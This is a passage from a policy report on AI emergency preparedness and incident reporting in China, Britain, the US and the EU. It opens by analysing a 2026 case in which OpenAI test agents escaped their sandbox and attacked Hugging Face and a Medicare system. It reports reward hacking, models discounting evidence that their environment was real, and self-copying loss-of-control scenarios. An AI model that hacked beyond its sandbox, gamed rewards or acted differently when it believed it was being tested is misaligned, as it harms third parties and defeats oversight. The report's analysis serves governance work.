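The outcome depends on the date and on what the assessor knows. On 12 July, with the attack under way, OpenAI had not confirmed that it could stop the agents because it did not know they were out. On a strict reading, that calls for immediate escalation, but nobody who knew about the attack could have said whether OpenAI had confirmed this. The Medicare break-in could also change the result, because it happened in June, within the proposal's window of about 90 days for similar behaviour by different models. Counting both break-ins as one pattern would have given officials confirmed harm in two countries, which is enough to escalate, but Australia did not know about its own case until September.

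Gomez and colleagues anticipated this problem, pointing out that developers see most of the early signs but have the least incentive to report them. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, recommends working out in advance who can observe each stage of an incident. In July 2026, only OpenAI could have started the process in time. The criteria are useful for deciding what to do with a report, but someone has to make sure the report arrives.

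### Warnings, or test failures with little harm

Many people read the incidents as a warning. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on Planned Obsolescence by one of METR's investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer said no language model had previously shown so much autonomy in a hacking operation. The agents also did things together that none could have done alone.

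Others see the break-ins as failed tests that did little harm. OpenAI had trained the models to be persistent, told them to hack, removed safeguards and given some of them impossible tasks. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that 17,600 recovered actions do not show that an AI went rogue, and that people should separate what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and data on its platform. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

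The sceptics are right about the damage and right that better sandboxes would have prevented much of it. Their explanation accounts less well for the agents' willingness to attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found training may have encouraged it. In some training runs, agents had been rewarded for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings, and a stronger sandbox would not remove that tendency.

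If the models attacked only because they thought they were in a simulation, the problem may be mostly one of test design. Anthropic's four incidents give this explanation some support, because the test instructions described a simulation when a misconfiguration had in fact connected the models to the internet. Yet Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The British replay is stronger evidence against the explanation, because the model attacked just as often when the testers told it that the target was real, although it may not have believed them. Newer Claude models attacked less in the same scenario but more often said that they were in a test, so their better behaviour is hard to interpret.

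The harm at Hugging Face seems to have been small mainly because the agents were pursuing a test score, and further damage would not have helped them get it. Hugging Face's defenders also helped limit the harm. OpenAI's barriers did not, since the agents got through them, and no government stepped in. Agents with the same abilities and a more destructive goal could have done much more damage in those 13 hours, before any government knew whom to call.

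## China: adding AI to a four-phase emergency system

In June 2026 OpenAI had no rule for when to stop a test that was going wrong. China's government has for years had rules on who must report an emergency, how to grade it and who takes command. Since 2025 it has been extending these rules to AI.

### Who takes command

Officials call the system "One Plan, Three Systems". The plan is really a large set of plans, with a national one at the top and others for ministries, provinces, cities and counties. The three systems are the organisations in charge, the working procedures and the laws. China built most of this after the SARS epidemic of 2003. The National People's Congress, in its *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007), divided the work into four phases, and the revised law, *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), keeps them:

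- Prevention and preparedness: county officials register dangerous sites, inspect them and order the owners to make them safe. Governments also write plans, store supplies and train rescue teams.
- Monitoring and early warning: officials collect data, ask experts how bad an event could be, and warn the public and neighbouring areas.
- Response and rescue: officials can evacuate people, close roads and requisition private equipment.
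- Recovery and reconstruction: officials restore services, find out what went wrong and report it to the level above.

The county government acts first. It must try to control the event immediately and report it to the next level of government, though it may skip a level if necessary. The current national plan, which Xinhua published as *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》* in February 2025, sorts most emergencies into four grades. Counties normally command the response to "general" events and cities the response to "larger" ones. Provinces command the response to "major" and "particularly major" events, and national leaders can set up their own command for the worst. Officials must immediately report a small event if it could grow into one of the top two grades.

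Warnings come before the event, so they have a separate scale, which rises from blue through yellow and orange to red. CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's English channel, describes blue as a possible general threat and orange as a likely serious one. After a blue or yellow warning, local officials activate their plan, gather more reports and publish forecasts and advice. After an orange or red warning, they can also put rescue teams on standby, evacuate people and close public places. Officials still choose which measures to take at each level. The central government or a ministry it names decides what counts as red, which is much harder to define for an AI model than for a river.

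### How AI entered the system

The 2025 plan was the first new national plan in almost 20 years, according to Peking University's *人工智能赋能应急管理体系和能力，筑牢国家安全发展防线* (2025). The plan lists "AI security" among the things officials should monitor, along with earthquakes, epidemics and unusual movements in financial markets. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes.

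The plan's wording supports a narrower conclusion, because AI appears in its monitoring list but not in its list of emergency types. That second list does include cyber security, data security and information security incidents. The Communist Party's central cyberspace office coordinates the response to these, so it would probably also handle an attack by AI agents. If someone used AI to start an epidemic, the National Health Commission would lead. China could then have the trouble Britain had with its lead departments, because officials may not know at first which kind of emergency they face.

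At a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, on 25 April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" to keep AI safe and controllable. He also wanted China to catch up, and the official account, reprinted by Shaanxi Normal University Affiliated Middle School (2025), gives prominence to breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software. In July 2026, at an international conference in Shanghai, Xi again asked for early warning and emergency response, and added that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026)).

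Regulators had been writing about loss of control since 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea through two versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document. The 2024 version raised the possibility that a future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. A third version came out in September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

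In October 2025 China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. The clause covers risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, but *AI Safety in China* notes that it is in the chapter on what the state supports and promotes, and creates no new binding obligations for developers.

The cyberspace regulator and other bodies issued more specific guidelines for AI agents in May 2026. Developers are to improve how they detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, though its standards let developers hire outside assessors.

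### One incident, phase by phase

The most detailed instructions for an AI emergency come from TC260, the national committee that writes cyber security standards. It published a draft in December 2024 and the final guidelines in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks (MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025)). Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) notes that the committee took the categories from an existing standard for cyber security incidents. The guidelines also set four levels of severity. In the draft, these ran from "particularly severe" down to "general" (Digital Policy Alert, 2024).

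The draft included a case in which an AI system gave misleading medical information, according to Werner's *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (2024). If a company's chatbot started telling parents to give their children a dangerously high dose of a common medicine, the duties listed in Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025) would apply roughly as follows.

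The first phase takes place before any incident. The company sets up a trained response team, writes measures for each type and level of incident, and rehearses them. It also keeps a library of keywords for catching harmful answers.

In the second phase, a monitoring tool scans the chatbot's questions and answers. One night it detects a series of answers with unusual doses and alerts the team.

In the third phase, the team first grades the incident by considering how important the service and its data are, how much business the company could lose and how much harm society may suffer. Two children are already in hospital, so the team settles on level 3, the second lowest. Incidents at level 3 and above require an immediate report, so the company tells the authorities that night. It switches off medical answers and investigates whether somebody tampered with the model or the model made a mistake.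 Then it corrects the fault and tests the service before restoring it.

In the fourth phase, the company reviews what it did, adds the case to its records and uses it in the next exercise. The law calls this phase "recovery and reconstruction", but a chatbot company has little to rebuild. TC260 named it "review and improvement" and moved service restoration to the third phase.

This procedure is sensible, but it has two weak points. Each company makes the first assessment of its own incident, so a company that wants to avoid attention can choose level 4 and file a routine report. The guidelines also implement rules for AI services offered to the public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test with no public users, so the guidelines might not cover a similar test in China.

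### The restrictions on OpenClaw

In early 2026, China's regulators had to deal with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run continuously and use other programs on a person's computer. Zhang and colleagues recount that it spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments.

In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that OpenClaw's "blurred trust boundaries" could let an attacker take it over or mislead it into doing things nobody had authorised. In March the national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand its user and "completely delete important information such as emails and core production data". By then central regulators were restricting its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. A state-backed industry alliance advised organisations to monitor the agent in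 real time and shut it down if it behaved abnormally.

Regulators imposed the restrictions within weeks of the first of these warnings, without waiting for a disaster. They could move fast partly because the state controls the organisations it restricted. It had much less control over private users, who could keep running copies they had already downloaded. Zhang and colleagues report no coloured warning or formal response level, so the episode is better evidence of how quickly Chinese regulators can act than of how well the four phases work. They also give no figures for data lost or accidents avoided, which would be needed to judge whether the restrictions were proportionate.

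### Fire-resistant buildings

Zhang and colleagues want to use frontier safety policies in the first two phases. Under these policies, developers commit to specific precautions if their models reach defined levels of dangerous ability. China could add the policies to its existing approval process for generative AI. Before a company offers a model to the public, it may have to register the model and pass a security assessment. A national standard from April 2025 calls for testing the model for 31 risks, documenting the training data and planning how to monitor the model in use.

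Under the proposal, the company would also have to submit a frontier safety policy that sets several thresholds above the model's current abilities and states what the company will do if the model reaches each one. The assessment would include tests of dangerous abilities, perhaps using a set the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed.

In November 2025, a government-affiliated institute reported on 15 Chinese models that write computer code and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a complete attack program from a model. A developer could set a threshold for that rate and decide in advance who may use a model that exceeds it.

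Regular tests after a model's release would serve as the monitoring phase. Zhang and colleagues compare them to the seismic stations that give early warning of earthquakes. This overstates what the tests can do, because a seismic station detects an earthquake that has already begun, while a test estimates what a model could do if asked.

| Phase | What TC260 recommends to providers | What Zhang and colleagues would add |
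|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Response team, plans, training, drills | Frontier safety policies; a direct channel between developers and the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Automatic alerts, data analysis | Regular tests for dangerous abilities; checks on data centres for AI systems copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Grading, reporting, repair, testing | Suspending access to critically dangerous models, including inside the company |
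| Recovery and reconstruction | Reviews and simulations | Investigations without blame; exercises based on near misses |

They prefer prevention to emergency response because, by the time a model shows a dangerous ability in the real world, the emergency may already have started. This argument is especially strong in China, where several leading developers let anyone download their models, so the last good chance to act is before release.

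Preparing for emergencies still matters because prevention can fail. OpenAI had a frontier safety policy in July 2026, but it did not keep the agents away from Hugging Face. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal covers only two of the four phases, and that thresholds work best for dangers people have anticipated and can measure.

Chinese developers would also have to change their habits. Seventeen of them signed safety commitments in December 2024, but a Concordia AI survey found that only 3 of 13 had published results from risk evaluations. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 international summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by December 2025. If companies needed a policy to register, they could not delay writing one in the same way, although they might set thresholds that their models were unlikely to reach.

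### The Chinese case for the system

Chinese officials and scholars see having one system for every kind of emergency as the main advantage. The Peking University publication describes emergency plans as guiding preparation in normal times and rescue in a crisis. A government that adds AI to its existing plans does not have to wait for a new law or agency. The national plan also puts prevention first. It advises officials to raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous, which is close to the advice Britain needed before Covid-19.

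Many Chinese policymakers also think of AI as a technology that governments can manage. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told AFP that Beijing sees it as "something closer to electricity or the automobile" (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*). Xue Lan, who chairs the country's expert committee on AI governance, argues for "agile governance". He says that because regulators cannot keep up with fast technical change, they should match their tools to the type of risk and adjust as they learn. Guidelines suit this approach because a committee can revise them faster than a legislature can amend a law.

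Chinese institutions have started to promote similar ideas abroad. A report from the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the cyberspace regulator, proposed international emergency procedures that could include suspending risky experiments and halting model releases, according to *AI Safety in China*. The industry ministry also contributed to a draft international guideline on AI security incidents, the ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026). But Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told AFP that China worries other countries may use "security" to restrict its technology.

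### Content, compliance and bad news

Most of China's binding and technical rules on AI were written to control harmful content. The research firm Trivium headlined its coverage of the TC260 guidelines *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that China's generative AI standards reflect leaders' concern about output the Communist Party considers objectionable. Keyword libraries can catch a forbidden phrase or a wrong dose, but they do little to stop an AI agent from secretly stealing passwords.

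*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's steady focus on content. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. The monitoring tools, reporting lines and trained teams built for content could also help with these dangers, once regulators decide what else the tools should look for.

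Companies can also ignore the guidelines. *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026) describes TC260's practice guidelines as technical documents that offer guidance, and CSET questions how closely companies racing to build new models will follow such standards. The Emergency Response Law is binding, and if a company's failure to take required precautions leads to a sufficiently serious emergency, officials can close its business and fine it up to 1 million yuan. That is a small sum for a large developer. Closure is a more serious threat, but a government that wants national champions in AI may be reluctant to use it.

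The system's hardest problem is getting officials to report bad news to their superiors. In April 2003 the central government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing after an army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that the capital had far more SARS cases than officials admitted. The 2007 law banned late and false reports, but in December 2019 the authorities in Wuhan were again slow to tell the public about a new disease.

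Local officials had similar reasons for silence both times. Their careers depended on their superiors, and an outbreak could disrupt the economy and make them look incompetent. The 2024 law tightens the rules by also banning officials from telling others to conceal information or from obstructing their reports. China Daily's *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies* (2024) presents prompt disclosure as one of the law's main aims. But the law also punishes officials whose poor prevention caused the emergency, so officials who report honestly can provide the first evidence against themselves.

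AI could make this worse. Local governments had adopted OpenClaw before Beijing restricted it, so they would have had to report their own mistake. A legal analysis cited by Zhang and colleagues describes the Chinese government as investor, customer and regulator of AI at once. Officials in a city that has invested in a developer may not want to hear that the developer's model is dangerous. Outsiders are also less likely to make problems public. Kevin Xu, a technology investor, told AFP that AI safety problems in China "don't get litigated or go viral in public".

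The law lets people bypass reluctant officials. Anyone can report an emergency or complain about an official who mishandles one, and the authorities must keep the complainant's identity confidential. The penalties for false information apply only to people who invent it or knowingly spread it. An engineer at an AI company might still hesitate to rely on that wording because of Li Wenliang's reprimand in Wuhan.

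## The United Kingdom: AI in the national resilience system

China wrote AI into an emergency plan that already covered most other dangers. Britain also has a well-developed emergency system and, since 2023, a government team that tests the most advanced AI models, but the two had few visible connections until the summer of 2026. In February 2026 an MP asked what mechanisms existed to coordinate preparations for a loss of control over AI across government. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, described research projects in his answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), but named no mechanism. Seven months later he announced that officials were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

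### Who does what

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025. In it, the government promised to keep assessing how ready the country is, help households and businesses prepare, and strengthen the public bodies that deal with emergencies. The Cabinet Office's progress report a year later, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), describes how the system works.

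The UK's resilience system starts with the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which is the source of the public risk register. Each risk has a lead department that estimates its likelihood and impact and is responsible for planning, response and recovery. The government kept this arrangement despite Hallett's criticism, but says it has strengthened the Cabinet Office's role in emergencies that affect the whole country.

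Since 2025 the Cabinet Office's COBR Directorate has handled both long-term resilience and immediate crises, which were previously split between separate teams. This should make it easier to apply lessons from one emergency when planning for the next. It could also let emergencies delay preparation, as they did before Covid-19.

The specialists in AI and hacking work at two other bodies, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The Institute studies what the most advanced models can do and helps developers improve their safeguards before release. It has relied on developers' agreement for access, not on a legal power. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) reports that, in the Institute's tests, the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The NCSC advises organisations on protecting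 their computers and helps them when a serious attack succeeds.

| Part of the system | Prevention | Preparedness | Monitoring | Reaction and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Risk Assessment | Shows which risks to reduce | Supplies scenarios for planning | Updates risks on a rolling basis | – |
| AI Security Institute | Works with developers on safeguards | Helps plan for incidents with AI agents | Tests new models | Offers technical expertise |
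| NCSC | Publishes security advice | Helps plan for incidents with AI agents | Tracks cyber threats | Helps victims of attacks |
| COBR Directorate | Coordinates work on priority risks | Writes contingency plans | Watches all types of risk | Coordinates departments |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | – | Makes local bodies plan | Makes local bodies assess risks | Provides temporary emergency powers |

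### Emergency powers and their limits

Part 1 of the Civil Contingencies Act requires councils, emergency services and health bodies to prepare for emergencies. Part 2 lets the government make emergency regulations, which can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including seizing property and banning travel.

If AI agents shut down the computers of several hospitals, the government could probably use these powers. The Act lists disruption to health services, energy, communications and the supply of money among the harms that can count as an emergency. The damage would have to be serious, the need urgent and the regulations proportionate. Ministers would also need to be satisfied that existing law might be too slow or too weak.

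Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they expire after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. They cannot ban strikes, force anyone into military service or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison.

The powers cover an emergency that is about to happen, but they are harder to use before anyone has been hurt. If an AI agent had copied itself onto rented machines and done nothing else, officials would have to argue, with very little evidence, that serious damage was close. British regulations would also be of little use against a data centre in Virginia, though they could require one in Slough to cut off a customer.

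Ministers have also been reluctant to use these powers. During Covid-19 they relied on public health law and a new Coronavirus Act instead. Defence Online (2026) reports that the Civil Contingencies Act is broadly considered fit for purpose, and that the government is consulting on a bigger role for regional mayors. A review of the Act is due to report in March 2027. The review would be a good time to settle whether ministers need a specific power to have an AI system switched off.

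### A chronic risk that can arrive in hours

Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that causes damage over years. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks. The Cabinet Office separated chronic risks from sudden emergencies by leaving them out of the 2023 register, to make it more useful to emergency planners.

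"Chronic" reasonably describes AI's effects on jobs and public trust, but not an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which took less than 13 hours. The classification matters because a risk in the national assessment gets a lead department and a worst-case scenario to plan for. Jarvis pointed out that the technology department kept its own AI risk register, which included loss of control. But the prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department in July 2026, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026), so somebody else has to maintain the register.

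The seven new risks in the 2026 register include cyberattacks on water, police and data systems, and a "digital resilience failure" based on the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. None of the additions that Defence Online and the Cabinet Office describe concerns an AI system acting by itself.

It makes sense to use the same plans for the consequences of human and AI cyber attacks, because a hospital without computers needs paper records in either case. Officials could therefore argue that the cyber entries are enough, but this argument is weaker for stopping an attack. To stop an AI agent, somebody has to find out whose model it is and where it is running, then get the developer or the data centre to turn it off. A plan for human hackers may not cover any of these steps.

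Scoring AI risks is also difficult. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says that the national assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Its two sources for this claim are from 2018 and 2021, and the Cabinet Office now gives a horizon of "two to five years". The longer horizon helps a little, but AI could change a great deal even in two years.

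The likelihood floor is a bigger problem because experts disagree so widely. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 1 in 1,000 a year and another puts it at 1 in 1 million. The first estimate is 100 times the floor and the second is a tenth of it. The government would plan for the danger only if officials believed the first expert.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has argued for assessing vulnerability as well as likelihood, by asking how fast a danger would develop and whether the government has a plan for it. Officials can answer these questions without agreeing on how likely the danger is. The government is reviewing its method and considering several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027.

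### Measuring what the government can do

The government already runs one exercise of this kind, the National Capabilities Assessment. It compares state capabilities, the specific things a government can do in an emergency, with what the worst-case scenarios would demand. In 2026 it covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged the results. The assessment is internal, and the Cabinet Office says it is addressing the "systemic findings" but does not say what they were.

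A parallel assessment of local areas gives some idea of the capabilities involved. It has covered, among others, the ability to evacuate and shelter people and to respond to excess deaths, floods, cyberattacks and telecoms failures. All of these capabilities would be useful in an AI emergency, but they mostly deal with the damage rather than the AI system causing it.

Mengesha and colleagues want to use the national assessment for AI. Their method, capability-based planning, is common in defence. Planners consider many different disasters instead of trying to predict which one will come. They work out what a government would have to do in each, and invest first in the abilities that are useful across many of them.

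#### Choosing the scenarios

The scenarios fall into four classes: loss of control, AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI-assisted biological threats, and concentration of power. Within each class, three either-or questions separate the scenarios. For loss of control, these are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has been improving itself. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the planners look for a scenario to fit each combination.

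This is meant to stop planners from choosing eight versions of the risk that worries them most. Of 15 national planning scenarios used in the United States, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials drew from them.

#### Rating a capability

The team listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with something to act on, such as "contain" and "computing power". A rater takes one capability and one scenario, answers three yes-or-no questions and gives two scores from 1 to 3.

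In an invented scenario, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers in a British data centre on Monday morning. The developer finds out and tells the government at 3 pm. By Tuesday morning the model will have spread to other countries. To rate the power to order a data centre to cut off a customer, the rater imagines the government using that power at 3 pm, when it would first know enough to act.

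| Question | Answer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it? | The copies are running and somebody has to stop them | Yes |
| Effectiveness: how much would it change the outcome? | It stops every copy | 3 (major) |
| Necessary: would the response fail without it? | The data centre will not act without a legal order, and nobody else can reach the machines | Yes |
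| Externalities: how much harm does the action itself do? | Other customers lose service for several hours, and some businesses have to close for the day | 2 (significant) |
| Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time? | Officials would have to find a legal power and the right engineers by Monday night | No |

If the answer to the last question is no, the government has to prepare the capability beforehand. For this capability, that could mean writing the legal order and keeping an up-to-date list of whom to call.

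#### Applying a decision rule

A government then chooses a rule that reflects its priorities. The pilot compared five such rules, and the invented example would pass three. The scenario in this example has a severity of 2, meaning a global catastrophe short of human extinction.

| Rule | What the capability needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of at most 2 | Pass |
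| Decisive only | Effectiveness of 3, externalities of at most 2 | Pass |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of 1 | Fail |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 | Pass |
| Worst case | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2, severity of 3 | Fail |

If the copies had instead spread to thousands of home computers, cutting off one data centre would achieve almost nothing, and the power to do so would fail every rule. The rater repeats this assessment for every scenario. A capability that passes the no-regret rule in 14 of 28 scenarios scores 0.5 on that rule, and the government can rank its capabilities by score.

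### Results and weaknesses of the pilot

The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and its ratings suggested that a government would usually need to prepare 12 of them in advance. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control, at 62 per cent. It was narrowest for cyberattacks, at 36 per cent, which makes sense because governments already have people who deal with them.

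Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, which mobilising institutions passed in only about 1 scenario in 25, compared with about a third for containing an AI system where it is deployed. Coordination helps in most emergencies but rarely ends one, while shutting down the AI is useful less often but can settle the outcome.

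Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them "may effectively hold nothing". That conclusion is too strong, because 12 was the highest number in any scenario and the ratings treat a response as either working or failing. A government that could shut down most copies of a model but was slow to restore services would be much better off than one that could do neither.

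The numbers deserve little trust, as the team admits. Its members wrote the scenarios and rated them themselves, with at most two ratings for each judgement. When several scenarios fitted, they preferred the more severe ones, which probably raised the demand for drastic measures. Rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios properly would require a large panel of experts, because there are 1,820 combinations, each with up to five answers. The team tried using AI models as raters, but somebody would have to check their answers against those of experts before relying on them.

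Better ratings would still leave other gaps. The method assesses whether a government would need a capability, not whether Britain has it. It also does not set triggers for using a capability or determine how much to spend on each one. Giving every scenario equal weight avoids forecasting, but lets whoever picks the scenarios partly decide the result.

The pilot's most useful advice is to name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis now, and to check that officials have working contacts at AI developers, software suppliers and allied regulators. This advice hardly depends on the numbers. Both steps take few resources, and OpenAI and Hugging Face showed in July how much time people can lose when they don't know whom to call.

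### Two other British approaches

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *Preparing for AI security incidents* in September 2025. Mengesha and colleagues say that the paper, like RAND's plan for loss of control, covers one kind of danger in depth and leaves out the others. That depth is still useful, because an official cannot work out from a ranking what a legal order should say.

The Government Office for Science took a much broader approach in *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, which describes five possible worlds. Aldane reports in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* that the scenarios are for testing whether a policy would work in different futures. For instance, a minister could ask whether a reserve team of AI engineers would be worth its cost in both the "Slow Burn" and "Take-off" worlds.

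The pilot team compared the five worlds with its own emergency scenarios, because the worlds do not cover what a government should be able to do in an emergency. Every scenario could happen in at least two of the worlds, but only 14 per cent fitted Slow Burn, the world in which AI progresses slowly. Someone who expects slow progress therefore has less reason to accept the pilot's priorities.

### What is in force and what is only announced

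After the summer's break-ins, ministers made a series of announcements. On 7 September Narayan, by then the AI minister, told Parliament that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), released on 12 October, mostly listed work in progress.

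| Status in early December 2026 | Measures |
|---|---|
| In place | Emergency powers under the 2004 Act; the AI Security Institute's tests; NCSC advice from August on using AI agents securely, which is not binding; the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce |
| Funded but still to be built | The response capability for incidents involving AI agents |
| Under way | Planning by the NCSC and the AI Security Institute for such incidents; wider use of AI to find flaws in government systems, after two pilots helped identify and fix more than 1,000 |
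| Under consideration | Reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses; protecting hospitals and utilities against loss of control |
| Due in 2027 | Review of the 2004 Act; changes to the national risk assessment; a large home defence exercise |

The measures under consideration would go through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill or the rules around it. The bill would make organisations that run essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, manage their cyber risks. That would help potential victims defend themselves, but Narayan said the organisations affected in the summer had already met the cyber security standards in their own countries. He also said following existing good practice in containing and monitoring the agents would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. Both statements suggest putting duties on whoever runs the agents.

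The same applies to near misses. A reporting rule that covered hospitals but not developers would have missed OpenAI's alert of 27 June. It would also have missed the institute's July test, unless it covered government testers.

*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, August 2023) recommended a systematic way of collecting and sharing analyses of AI incidents. More than three years later, the government is still considering how to do it.

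It is also unclear who would be in charge during an AI emergency. In July, Burnham set up the AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, a former science minister, who reports directly to him. The taskforce has taken over responsibility for the AI Security Institute. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence welcomed the taskforce but worried that it might lack focus. Direct access to the prime minister would help in a crisis, but a team that makes AI policy is not necessarily ready to run an emergency response at night. In August, Mengesha and colleagues found that no body was responsible for working out, across departments, what the government needs to be able to do about AI. A UK Parliament committee has found that departments' responsibilities for national security in general are similarly unclear.

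The Institute for Government, a think tank, also considers the preparations unfinished, as shown by its *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, published in December. Prime Minister Burnham had already told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree in 2027 on keeping AI under human control. Britain has a practical reason to want such an agreement, because many of the data centres it might need to shut down in an emergency are in other countries.

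## The United States and the European Union: reporting laws and plans for reaction

In December 2026 Britain was still considering whether to make companies report serious AI incidents. California and the European Union already required such reports, and a similar New York law was about to take effect. But none of these laws clearly required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, and an official who received a report might have had little power to act on it.

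### What companies have to report

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, so American reporting duties come from state laws. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a frontier safety policy and all frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes.

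California lets AI companies choose their own precautions, but makes them disclose the evidence and has public bodies check it. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the state does this because AI changes so fast that early rules may be wrong, while late rules may leave people unprotected. Lawmakers can write better rules once they know more, provided the evidence reaches them.

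New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill too vague and signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it closer to SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). New York still requires reports much sooner, within 72 hours instead of 15 days (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois has passed a similar law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

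The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One applies to companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, regardless of how people use them. The other applies to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI for sensitive uses such as ranking job applicants, even if the software is simple.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems |
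|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | Providers of models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10^25 calculations | Providers of AI systems for listed sensitive uses |
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds | Death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms |
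| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office | National regulators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by member states |
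| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Originally 2 August 2026; the Commission proposed December 2027 or later |

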